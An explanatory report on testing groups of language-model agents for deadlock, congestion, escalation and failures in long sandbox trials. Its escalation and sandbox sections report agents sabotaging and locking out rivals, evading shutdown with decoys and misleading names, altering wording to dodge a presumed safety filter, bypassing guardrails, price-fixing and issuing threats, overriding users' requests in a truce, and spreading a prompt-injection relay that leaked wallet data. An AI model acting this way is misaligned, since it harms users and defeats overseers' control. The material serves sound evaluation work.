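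The classic model of deadlock is the dining-philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra formulated in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If each picks up the left fork and holds it while waiting for the right one, all four of Coffman's conditions for deadlock hold and nobody ever eats.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns this problem into a test for language-model agents. At each step, an agent can grab its left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. If two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. An agent that holds both forks at the end of a step eats, and both forks become free. A deadlock occurs when all the forks are taken and no agent has two. The standard prompt describes deadlock and tells the agents to avoid it.

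If all five agents reach for their left forks on the first step, they deadlock immediately, but a deadlock can also take longer. In this worked example, every agent takes its left fork and then its right, but agent 5 waits one step before starting. Each agent's left fork has the same number as the agent, so agent 1 needs forks 1 and 2, and agent 5 needs forks 5 and 1.

| Step | What happens | Agents left holding one fork |
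|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents 1 to 4 take their left forks, and agent 5 waits | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | Agents 4 and 5 reach for fork 5. Agent 4 gets it and eats | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Agents 3 and 4 reach for fork 4. Agent 3 gets it and eats. Agent 5 takes fork 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | Agents 2 and 3 reach for fork 3. Agent 2 gets it and eats. Agent 4 takes fork 4 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | Agents 1 and 2 reach for fork 2. Agent 1 gets it and eats. Agent 3 takes fork 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
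| 6 | Agents 1 and 5 reach for fork 1. Agent 1 gets it. Agent 2 takes fork 2 | All five: deadlock |

The group eats four meals in five steps and then gets stuck. A tester who stopped after step 5 would see only a group that seemed to share well. Agent 5's short delay postpones the deadlock but doesn't prevent it, because all five agents still follow the same rule.

### What DPBench found

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five models and a program that chose its actions at random. They ran each for 20 or 30 episodes of up to 30 steps, with five agents and no messages.

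| Agents | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

No model did better than random choice when all the agents acted at once. GPT-5.2 may not have done worse than random choice, since its deadlock rate could be anywhere between 11% and 47% based on 20 episodes.

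When agents act in turn, each can see what the previous one did, which was enough for most of the models to avoid deadlock. Test software that runs agents one at a time can therefore hide a deadlock that would occur in real use.

The 60% deadlock rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is misleading because Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count some episodes that run out of time as deadlocks. In these episodes, the agents mostly alternated between waiting and trying to take forks they couldn't get, and nobody ate. But across all the episodes played in turn, the Claude groups averaged about 2.3 meals, while the Gemini groups averaged 1.7 and had no deadlocks.

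The researchers then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often when all the agents acted at once.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 4 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 17 |
| Prompt to predict what the neighbors will do | 5% | 18 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 8 |
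| Prompt with a fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 22 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 33 |

Several rounds of messages, a prompt that explains how to coordinate, and a larger group therefore all mattered. One round probably fails because all the agents announce their plans at once and then have to act before they can revise them. With Llama 4 Maverick, deadlocks rose from 77% to 93% after one round of messages, though that could be chance. Letting Gemini agents remember the last few steps made no detectable difference.

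Under the fixed order, even-numbered agents were to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. A deadlock requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side, so it can't happen if they all follow this rule.

The effect of group size is harder to explain. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a complete ring is less likely to form among ten agents than among five. But if agents chose independently and five formed a ring 90% of the time, ten would still form one about 81% of the time. The agents may have behaved differently because the prompt mentioned ten philosophers, so a developer shouldn't rely on a larger group to prevent deadlock.

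### Avoiding deadlock without eating

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026) tested newer models and compared meals with a combined score. Each of five agents had five turns, and the order changed at random every round. Eating now took a turn of its own, so a meal needed at least three turns and a group could eat at most five meals.

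| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.45 |

Mistral's agents ate nothing but scored higher than two other models' agents that did eat. The score gives 1 point for avoiding deadlock and up to 0.5 for meals, then subtracts penalties for unequal meals and for choosing to wait. If one agent out of five eats once, the group gains 0.02 points for the meal and loses 0.048 for inequality. A group that eats one, two or three meals therefore scores lower than a group that eats none and waits equally often.

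A smaller DeepSeek model got a perfect score because the test software couldn't read any of its actions, so nothing happened. Developers should report deadlocks and completed work separately, and check that a group of agents that does nothing fails the test.

### Why copies of one model collide

Copies of a model that see the same situation tend to make the same choice at the same moment. Suppose two copies choose among K options with the same probabilities p₁ to p_K. The chance that they choose the same one is

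p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²,

which is at least 1/K. With eight options, they collide at least 12.5% of the time even if they spread their choices perfectly. If each chooses one favorite 90% of the time, they collide more than 81% of the time.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to give copies of a model different names or roles. Two agents running the same Qwen3.5 model had ten steps to collect eight balls, and an agent got a ball only if the other didn't choose it in the same step. The prompt told them to work out a division of labor from the scene and their own role. With temperature, the model's randomness setting, at zero, agents with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of episodes. The success rate rose to 92.7% when they were called "A0" and "A1", and to 100% when they were called leader and follower.

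Raising the temperature to 1 helped much less, with identical agents succeeding in only 11.3% of episodes. But when Yuan and colleagues kept the labels and removed the instructions for dividing the work, the leader and follower failed every time at temperature zero.

People collide much less often than copies of the same model do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs to name things such as a letter or a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Copies of the same model agreed 27% of the time on average across 16 models, and people 4%. When the reward was for matching, the copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%.

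*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better than most small open-weight models in two-player games that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other. These games had one round and no messages. The study left both models out of its larger team games because of the cost, so the results don't show how they would do in a larger team.

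Anthropic saw the same problem in more realistic work. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop" for their copy of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the others helps an agent in the short run but hurts everyone if they all do it, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed each other at once, even though they could talk to each other.

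A developer can estimate the risk of such collisions by running a single agent from the same starting situation 30 times and comparing its first actions. If 18 of the 30 are the same, as with the branch names, at least 35% of pairs of runs would collide.

### When agents overload a system

Identical choices can also waste a resource that has enough room for everyone. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini choose between two roads every day. A trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and up to 100 minutes if they all take the same road.

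When the agents knew only about their own past trips, almost all of them switched roads every day. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. All 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the road that had been faster. The typical average trip was 96 minutes, compared with about 61 if each agent had flipped a coin.

Telling the agents which road had been less crowded cut the average travel time to 64 minutes. But when Ezaki and colleagues added a warning that many others would see the same tip and switch, about 96% of agents crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any of them could have saved over an hour by switching alone, yet they were still stuck after 100 rounds.

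Another cause of the flood of requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment is that each agent has a reason to ask more often. If a system gives each free slot to the next request that arrives, an agent that asks twice as often as the others gets about twice as many slots. If all the agents double their rate, each gets the same share as before, but the system has twice as many requests to handle. In one of Anthropic's runs, the system received about 20,500 requests for every job it accepted.

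### Ways to break the symmetry, and their costs

**Different models or information.** When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models, the models chose the same answer less often, even when they needed to match. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent uses a light to tell another whether it has seen a cat or a dog. Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean a dog.

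Giving agents different information can reduce congestion without changing the model. When Ezaki and colleagues gave a traffic warning to only 5 of 20 agents and the latest travel times to the rest, the average trip fell from 71 to 65 minutes. But the developer has to get the proportion right, because warning all 20 raised the average to 95 minutes.

**Random delay.** Suppose five agents each wait a random number of minutes, from 1 to 10, before making a one-minute request. The chance that they all choose different minutes is 30%. Choosing from 100 minutes raises the chance to 90%, but it also raises the average wait to about 50 minutes. In DPBench, agents told to wait sometimes ate only 8 meals, compared with 22 under the fixed order.

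The software should choose the random delay, because a language model may use random numbers poorly. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) gave each agent a private random number in a game that rewards being in the minority. The stronger model's choices matched a coin-flip rule based on that number only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

With five agents in DPBench, a fixed order produced the most meals but shared them less equally than any other condition. Agreed rules can also lead agents to earn less than they could. In the cat-and-dog game, Hayler and colleagues gave the agents shared written principles for coordinating. The agents then stopped guessing what the light meant and paid to reveal the animal, which earned 5 points instead of the 10 they could have earned with a shared signal.

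Rules also have to reach every agent, including any that belong to another company. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

Locks prevent collisions, but they can be slow. According to *CoAgent* (2026), locks that databases hold for milliseconds can last for minutes with language-model agents, because an agent keeps the lock while it thinks. Deadlocks then become routine. Agents can instead work without locks and start over after a conflict, but then they lose everything the model has done so far.

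### Running the test

Suppose a server can complete 20 jobs an hour. The developer could give the agents 10, 20 and then 40 jobs an hour in total. At 10, the server has spare capacity, so long waits suggest poor coordination. At 40, some agents have to wait, but the server should still complete about 20 jobs an hour. If it completes far fewer, the agents are probably wasting capacity by competing for it.

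The agents should run at the same time and respond at their normal speed. In some episodes, they should all start together with identical memories, as might happen after an outage or at the start of a working day. In others, they should start at different times. If failures occur only when the agents start together, staggering their starts may be enough to fix the problem.

The test also needs to run with as many agents as the developer plans to release. Collisions between two agents are a poor guide to how fifty agents will share two roads, and participation can fall in large teams.

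Running an agent alone shows how long the work takes without competition. Another useful comparison is random choice, where each of N agents sharing C slots requests one with probability C/N. With three agents and one slot, at least two agents request it at once, overloading the resource, in 26% of rounds. Mori and Johnson (2026) used this comparison for small groups of language-model agents in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. Smaller models overloaded the resource in 54% of rounds and larger models in 73%, compared with about 26–31% for random choice. The larger and smaller models ran under somewhat different conditions, so the gap between them may not be due to size.

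The logs should include at least these measures, some of which resemble those that *Position* (2026) proposes for benchmarks:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Time from an agent's first request until it gets the resource | The longest waits grow throughout the run |
| Requests per completed job | All requests, including refused ones, divided by finished jobs | It rises while the number of finished jobs stays flat |
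| Share of agents acting | Agents that took a useful action in the last few minutes, divided by all agents with work left | It falls while work remains |
| Same-choice rate | Share of pairs that choose the same target at the same time | It is higher than random choice would give |
| Wasted work | Tokens spent on work that the agents later throw away or repeat | It rises faster than the load |

### Telling deadlock from other delays

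A time limit alone can't distinguish a deadlock from slow work. If a job takes ten minutes alone and five agents must use the resource one at a time, the last should finish after about 50 minutes. A 30-minute limit would count that run as a failure. A limit of perhaps twice the expected time makes more sense, and saving the state of any unfinished run lets the developer try the checks below.

| What is happening | What the logs show | How to check |
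|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Agents hold resources and wait for one another in a ring | Free one resource by hand. The agents in the ring should start to finish |
| Slow progress | Resources change hands and jobs keep finishing | Extend the run. The remaining jobs should finish |
| Overload | Many requests per finished job | Limit how often each agent can ask. More jobs should finish |
| Polite inaction | Resources are free, but agents leave them for others | Tell one agent to go first. It should start work |

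Counting finished jobs can reveal that a group is getting nothing done, which counting how often agents choose to wait can miss. Mistral's agents chose to wait in only 6% of their actions, yet they never ate. A record of who holds each resource helps explain why.

Several problems can occur in the same run. For example, if the developer breaks a deadlock by freeing one resource by hand, the agents may deadlock in the same way a few steps later. The developer should therefore keep the run going after each check and count how many more jobs the agents finish.

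## Testing for escalation between agents with conflicting instructions

Agents that deadlock over a shared resource can often all succeed by taking turns, but this doesn't help agents whose instructions contradict each other, because each has a reason to undo the other's last action. A developer needs to know how forcefully such agents will act, whether they will stop by themselves, and what happens to their users' requests if they stop.

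### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on agents with conflicting instructions, inspired by behavior it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. All three could also change a fourth machine, which ran a server program written in Python. One copy had to rewrite this program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

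When agents found their work overwritten, all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though different instructions could also have explained it. They began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Agents shut down one another's programs, left scripts running to do this repeatedly, and locked one another out of their accounts. Some disguised their code as a rival's. Anthropic describes the worst of this behavior as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

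The agents sometimes recognized how forceful a step was. One Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable for everyone. An agent in a conflict can see a lockout as the responsible way to end it, and the other two agents can reason the same way.

### How the conflicts ended

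The researchers sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent ended the conflict by taking away the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down |
| Unsettled | The conflict was still going when the time ran out |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce, so the true rate in this setup is probably between 94% and 99%. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

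In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left apologies in the project, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

But an episode could count as a truce even if an agent had acted aggressively earlier. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, later restored their access and then agreed to a truce. The 98% therefore measures only how the conflicts ended. On a live system, an hour without access could do serious damage even if the agents later agreed to a truce.

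### Do newer models show more restraint?

Newer models clearly settle more of these conflicts, but it is much less clear that they use less force. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked out other agents before resolving a conflict productively. It concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly. Acting quickly may have raised their truce rate, since an agent that wins control early has hours left to reconsider.

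Tests of single agents also suggest that newer models aren't always more restrained. For its system card on Mythos 5, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively without permission, such as by deleting files or changing a live database. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive step and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 took destructive actions and bypassed safety guardrails more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to have wider effects. Overall, only 1–2% of sessions were flagged for such behavior.

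A developer who chose between these models by truce rate alone could therefore pick the one more likely to do damage. The two results are consistent because the first depends on an agent's last decision in a conflict and the second on its next step when something blocks it.

Anthropic suspects that settling a conflict depends partly on whether a model considers the other agents' thinking and likely reactions. It blames the worst behavior of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their failure to do this. But an agent that can predict its rivals' reactions can also use that ability to get its own way.

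Readiness to make deals can also be a risk. Anthropic's system card also reports results from Vending Bench Arena, the simulation of competing vending businesses. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to initiate price-fixing. It also sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. The same tendency to contact rivals might explain both the truces and the price-fixing, although neither experiment was designed to test this.

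Training against one of these problems can make another worse. According to Anderson, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in the vending simulation after Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. A developer who changes an agent to reduce either aggression or collusion should therefore retest for both.

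### When a truce fails the users

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter by comparing how well the program performed in each language and agreeing that the winner would take over. In one case the Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win such a contest, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to look as if it was picking a measure because it favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and gave up on what their users had asked for.

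*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that this truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents made a deal that dropped two of the three users' requests. This criticism is fair, although at least two users were bound to be disappointed if only one version could replace the original. The problem is that the agents chose which two, using a standard that one of them had proposed because it expected to win.

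The users may have cared about something other than performance. For example, one might have wanted Go because the staff already knew it. If they had heard about the conflict, they might also have agreed to leave the program in Python until they had discussed it.

A tester should record whether the agents agreed, and also whether each user learned of the conflict before anyone made a choice that would be hard to reverse. Under that rule, agents that stop and ask for a person pass, and agents that hold a contest and install the winner fail, even though both groups reached a truce.

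### What the setup leaves open

All three agents in each episode ran the same model. This could make fights more likely, if the copies all assume the worst at the same moment, or truces more likely, if they find each other's proposals unusually persuasive. The results therefore don't show what would happen if, say, a Claude agent and a GPT agent had conflicting instructions.

The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, which made the lockouts possible. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the researchers created the conflict and granted these rights, and that the two rarely occur together in normal use. The 98% truce rate and the frequency of sabotage are therefore poor guides to what happens in real deployments.

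Anthropic also does not describe any direct way for the agents to contact the people who instructed them. Agents that wanted help left a note in the project's files. Some of the agents that continued the conflict might have stopped if they could have messaged their user and received an answer.

Agents have also come into conflict by accident. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5, Anthropic found a case where faulty software had started agents in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. They were supposed to be solving math problems, so they had no conflicting instructions, but many of them shut down the agents they shared resources with. They also tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for instance by giving their programs misleading names or launching decoys.

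Some of these agents didn't realize that other agents were shutting them down. They thought a safety filter was doing it because of certain words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary, which would not have ended the conflict.

Anthropic calls such fights very rare and observed only this one instance, but that is out of all the traffic it monitored, most of which probably didn't involve agents sharing a folder by mistake. Once the mistake had happened, fighting seems to have been common. To estimate the risk, a developer needs to know both how often agents end up in the same workspace and how often they fight when they do.

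In TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*, four security practitioners who had read about the code-migration experiment recommended safeguards, including a separate identity for each agent, narrow permissions, human approval for sensitive actions and a way to shut agents down. Most of the four work for companies that sell security products or services, but the advice is sensible. An agent without permission to disable another's account can't lock it out that way, but it could still overwrite the other's work, so narrow permissions might only change the form of the conflict.

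In many of the truces, agents documented what they had done and asked for a person, so Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs overstated the problem when he said that the agents had not reported their harmful actions to their operators afterwards. Krell also pointed out that a human developer in the same position would message a colleague and might wait days for a resolution, while agents can do a great deal of damage in that time. A realistic test should therefore include people who answer slowly.

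### False alarms on Wikipedia

A log can show agents repeatedly undoing one another's work even when they aren't in conflict. Researchers disagreed about whether Wikipedia's bots, the programs that make routine edits to the encyclopedia, were in conflict when they undid one another's changes.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They measured disagreement by counting reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. On the English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 reverts each for humans. However, bots made far more edits than people, and a smaller share of bots' edits were reverts. The paper describes "sterile 'fights'" between bots that sometimes lasted for years.

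In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined bot activity in seven languages up to 2016, including 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another in an article. In 93.9% of these cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other on that article. Only about 1.5% were part of an exchange of more than two reverts. The median revert came 62 days after the edit it undid, which would be slow for a conflict.

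About 96% of the reverts came from tidying links. When a person renames an article, for example, old titles may point to the wrong place until a bot repairs them. In 2009 someone changed the punctuation in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot repaired a link. Months later another person changed the title back, and DarknessBot repaired the same link, which restored the text from before Xqbot's edit. That counted as a revert, even though both bots were doing the same job with the same code and any disagreement was between the people who had renamed the article.

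The two studies also counted replies differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time and found that they often reverted each other. Geiger and Halfaker counted a revert as a reply only if it was on the same article. Two bots that clean up after people on hundreds of pages will each sometimes undo the other's edits, which could look like a long-running conflict under the first method but harmless under the second.

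Geiger and Halfaker had both worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they had a stake in the outcome. But they published their data and code, and their examples are strong evidence that most of these reverts were routine maintenance.

Some Wikipedia bots did have real conflicts. In one, Wikipedia's editors had decided to rename a category of articles about video games. An administrator told a bot called Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to update the page that another bot, RussBot, relied on. Both bots followed their instructions correctly, so RussBot kept moving the articles back and Cydebot kept moving them again until RussBot's developer noticed.

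Another conflict began when a bug made CyberBot II remove part of each reference with a dead link, when it was supposed to add an archived copy. AnomieBOT restored the missing text and CyberBot II removed it again, 41 times in four days on one page. CyberBot II's automatic comment described these edits as rescuing sources. A tester should therefore check what an agent did rather than rely on its description.

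The bots repeated the same edits without escalating, so their conflict was a livelock. In the code-migration experiment, by contrast, agents went from replacing one another's work to blocking one another. Counting clashes can't distinguish these patterns, so the tester also has to measure how forceful each action is.

### Planting a conflict

The best conflict for a test is one that could plausibly arise in use. In the website example, heavy traffic and a tight budget would set the scaling agent against the cost agent. Neither agent should know the other's instructions at the start. The developer also needs two controls:

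| Version | Setup | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The agents have instructions that can't both be met | How forceful the agents become |
| Compatible instructions | The same agents share the same system, with a budget large enough for both | Whether sharing a system is enough to start a fight, as it was for the agents solving math problems |
| Solo control | One agent works alone while a scheduled program keeps undoing its changes | Whether the agent uses force against any obstacle |

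If an agent sabotages the scheduled program too, the developer has found an individual fault.

The conflict version should then vary what the agents are allowed to do and whom they can reach. With narrow permissions, each agent can change only its own files and the shared system. With wide permissions, it can also stop other programs and change accounts. The agents could be unable to message anyone, able to message only each other, or able to message each other and a person who takes half an hour to reply. Running 20 episodes of four hours each for all six combinations would take 480 hours, or 20 days in a single sandbox.

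Runs should continue for a while after the agents settle. A truce may break down, and an agent that has locked the others out may later let them back in. Stopping at the first lockout would have misclassified some of the Mythos episodes.

### A ladder of force

To compare moves, the developer can place each one on a fixed scale. One possible ladder has six rungs:

| Rung | What the agent does to the other | Example |
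|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves it alone | Works in a separate copy, or stops |
| 1 | Talks about the conflict | Asks the other agent to wait, or tells a person |
| 2 | Undoes its work | Puts its own version back |
| 3 | Stops what it is doing | Shuts down its running program |
| 4 | Keeps stopping it automatically | Leaves a script running that repeats rung 3 |
| 5 | Takes away its ability to act | Closes its account |

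The order is partly a matter of judgment and may need changing for other systems, but the developer should set it before looking at any results. A separate yes-or-no column should record whether the agent hid its action, because an agent can hide a mild action as well as a severe one. Hidden actions also take people longer to discover.

Failed attempts should go on the same rung as successful ones, marked as failed. Suppose narrow permissions cut lockouts from 12 in 20 episodes to none, but agents still attempt them in 11. The permissions prevent lockouts, but the agents are about as aggressive as before and could do harm if someone later widened their access.

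Whoever codes the actions should first do so without seeing the agents' explanations, so that a polite justification can't make a lockout seem milder. When Anthropic used a model to judge destructive behavior, it showed the judge only the actions, without the reasoning or commentary. In a second pass, the coder should read the context and set aside any action that the affected agent or a person had agreed to. Otherwise, an agent that deletes another's harmful script as part of a truce would seem to be attacking it, much like the link-repairing bots on Wikipedia.

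### Is each reply stronger than the last?

The developer can now compare each move with the reply to it. Suppose agent A restores its version (rung 2) and B does the same (also rung 2). A then shuts down B's program (rung 3), B leaves a script that keeps shutting down A's program (rung 4), and A closes B's account (rung 5). Three of the four replies are stronger than the move before. In the fight between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II, no reply was stronger than the move before it.

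With three or more agents, an agent may not be responding to the move just before its own in the log. The log should therefore record what each agent had noticed by the time it acted, and who or what it blamed. This would also reveal when agents blame the wrong cause, as the agents that blamed a safety filter did.

The share of stronger replies can mislead because the ladder has a top and a bottom. An agent that picked its rung at random would answer a rung 1 move with something stronger 67% of the time, and a rung 4 move only 17% of the time. It would seem to escalate early in a conflict and de-escalate later, even though its choices were random.

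The scripted-partner test for estimating loop gain can settle the question if the partner makes a rung 2 move in half the runs and a rung 4 move in the other half. If the agent typically replies on rung 2 in the first group and on rung 4 or 5 in the second, it is matching or exceeding the force used against it. The rungs aren't evenly spaced, so their numbers can't be used directly in Richardson's equations, but the results show whether the agent has the kind of reaction that drives escalation in his model. If a joint run has already turned violent, a replay test can check whether the violence depends on live partners.

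For each combination of permissions and channels, the developer should report at least:

- the highest rung that any agent reached or tried to reach
- the share of replies that were stronger than the move they answered
- how often an agent told a person about the conflict before anyone reached rung 3
- what damage remained at the end
- whether each user got what they asked for or had a say in the outcome

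These measures can point to different fixes. If the highest rung agents reach is lower when they can contact a person, the released system should include that channel. If agents have the channel but still settle the conflict among themselves, they may need an explicit instruction to stop and report when they find that another agent has conflicting orders. The developer can then rerun the same conflict with the slow-replying person to see whether the agents wait for the answer.

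## Running many agents together in a sandbox for days or weeks

Most of the tests so far last minutes or hours. In a co-deployment trial, a developer runs the actual agents together for days or weeks, with their real tools and memory, in a sandbox where they can't reach real systems or people. This is expensive, and each trial shows only one way events could unfold, but some failures take days or weeks to develop.

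### What a longer run adds

Some agents act too slowly for a short test. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used OpenClaw, an open-source program that by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If a false report passes through one agent every 30 minutes, it takes three hours to pass through six agents, and a one-hour test would end after it had passed through two.

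An agent's memory can lead it to treat a guess as a fact. In the AI Village, a long-running project, agents built on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals together. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent updates a memory file after 40 actions and condenses the file when it gets too long. After enough rounds, only the conclusions remain. An agent may then rely on its own note that it has checked something, with no way to see how.

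Reputation also takes time to build. If an agent has given good advice for two weeks, other agents may accept its next mistake without checking.

Groups of agents also develop habits. Anthropic told 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum where they could talk. The agents built their own tools and, although they all had the same instruction, began to specialize in particular kinds of flaw.

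Some agent behaviors do harm only later. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes TerraLingua, a simulated society of agents with limited resources and finite lifespans. According to Kozobarich, when researchers prompted these agents to be creative, they made more artifacts at first but put less effort into gathering resources, and the society became less stable. In a short test that counted artifacts, the new prompt would have looked like an improvement.

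### Setting up the sandbox

| Part | Purpose | Check before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of real services | Agents can send email, book and pay without affecting anyone | Compare the copy's replies, delays and errors with the real service's |
| Fake money and data | Losses and leaks do no harm | Search for real names, passwords and account numbers |
| A separate identity for each agent | The developer can see who acted and cut off one agent | Try to act as one agent with another's credentials |
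| A shared log with message origins | The developer can trace an action back to what prompted it | Pass a message through three agents and find its source from the log alone |
| Spending caps | A loop can't run up an unlimited bill | Let a scripted agent call the model until the cap stops it |
| Stop control | One person can halt everything at once | Use it while agents and background programs are running |

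A developer can trace leaks by giving every agent different fake data, such as its own invented account number. If that number turns up in another agent's messages, the developer knows which agent it leaked from.

Identities need to be based on something an agent can't change or misread. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher switched to the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the trick in a channel where it had already dealt with that person, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and deleted its own memory files. Another agent in the study, asked only to compare notes with a colleague, misread its own posts in a shared channel as coming from a second copy of itself and published its source code to compare the two.

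The group needs a total spending cap in addition to the cap on each agent. If 100 agents can each spend $20 a day, they can spend $28,000 in two weeks without any agent exceeding its cap. The log should record every time an agent reaches its cap, because an agent that has run out of money can look like one that chose to stop.

### Testing the containment and the stop control

During 2026, agents under test at several organizations reached outside systems and one another, so a developer has to test the containment as well as the agents. A script on each agent's machine can try everything the sandbox should forbid, such as contacting an outside address, opening another agent's private files or editing the log. Then a capable agent told to find a way out can look for gaps that the script's author missed, while a person watches.

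*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation in which the institute deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools. AISI now requires its teams to justify such access. A local copy of the necessary software would remove much of the need for it. AISI also found that errors in some prompts had led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits, which may have encouraged them to go beyond those limits. Tests that deliberately set impossible tasks, like Anthropic's code-migration experiment, therefore need especially tight containment.

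Stopping the agents may not stop the programs they have started. When a researcher asked one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* to keep checking a file, it started two background scripts with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. A stop control should pause whole machines from outside, cut their network connections, and save their state for later reruns. To test it, the developer can start a harmless script that logs the time every second, press stop, and check that the log ends at that moment.

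Someone also has to decide when to stop a run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, the owner of two agents made the opposite mistake, shutting one down because they seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. The owner then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

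Written rules could have helped in both cases. For example, any contact with an outside address might automatically pause the trial, while a very long conversation might only prompt someone to check who started it. Applying them also requires monitoring during the test. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of an alert, but the alert came from general network monitoring, after the agents had already acted.

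### Microsoft's network of over 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a trial on an internal platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a person. A timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and spend money from a wallet. They also voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of conversation history.

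The researchers played the attackers and planted the messages. One message was framed as a relay game, with instructions for the recipient to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

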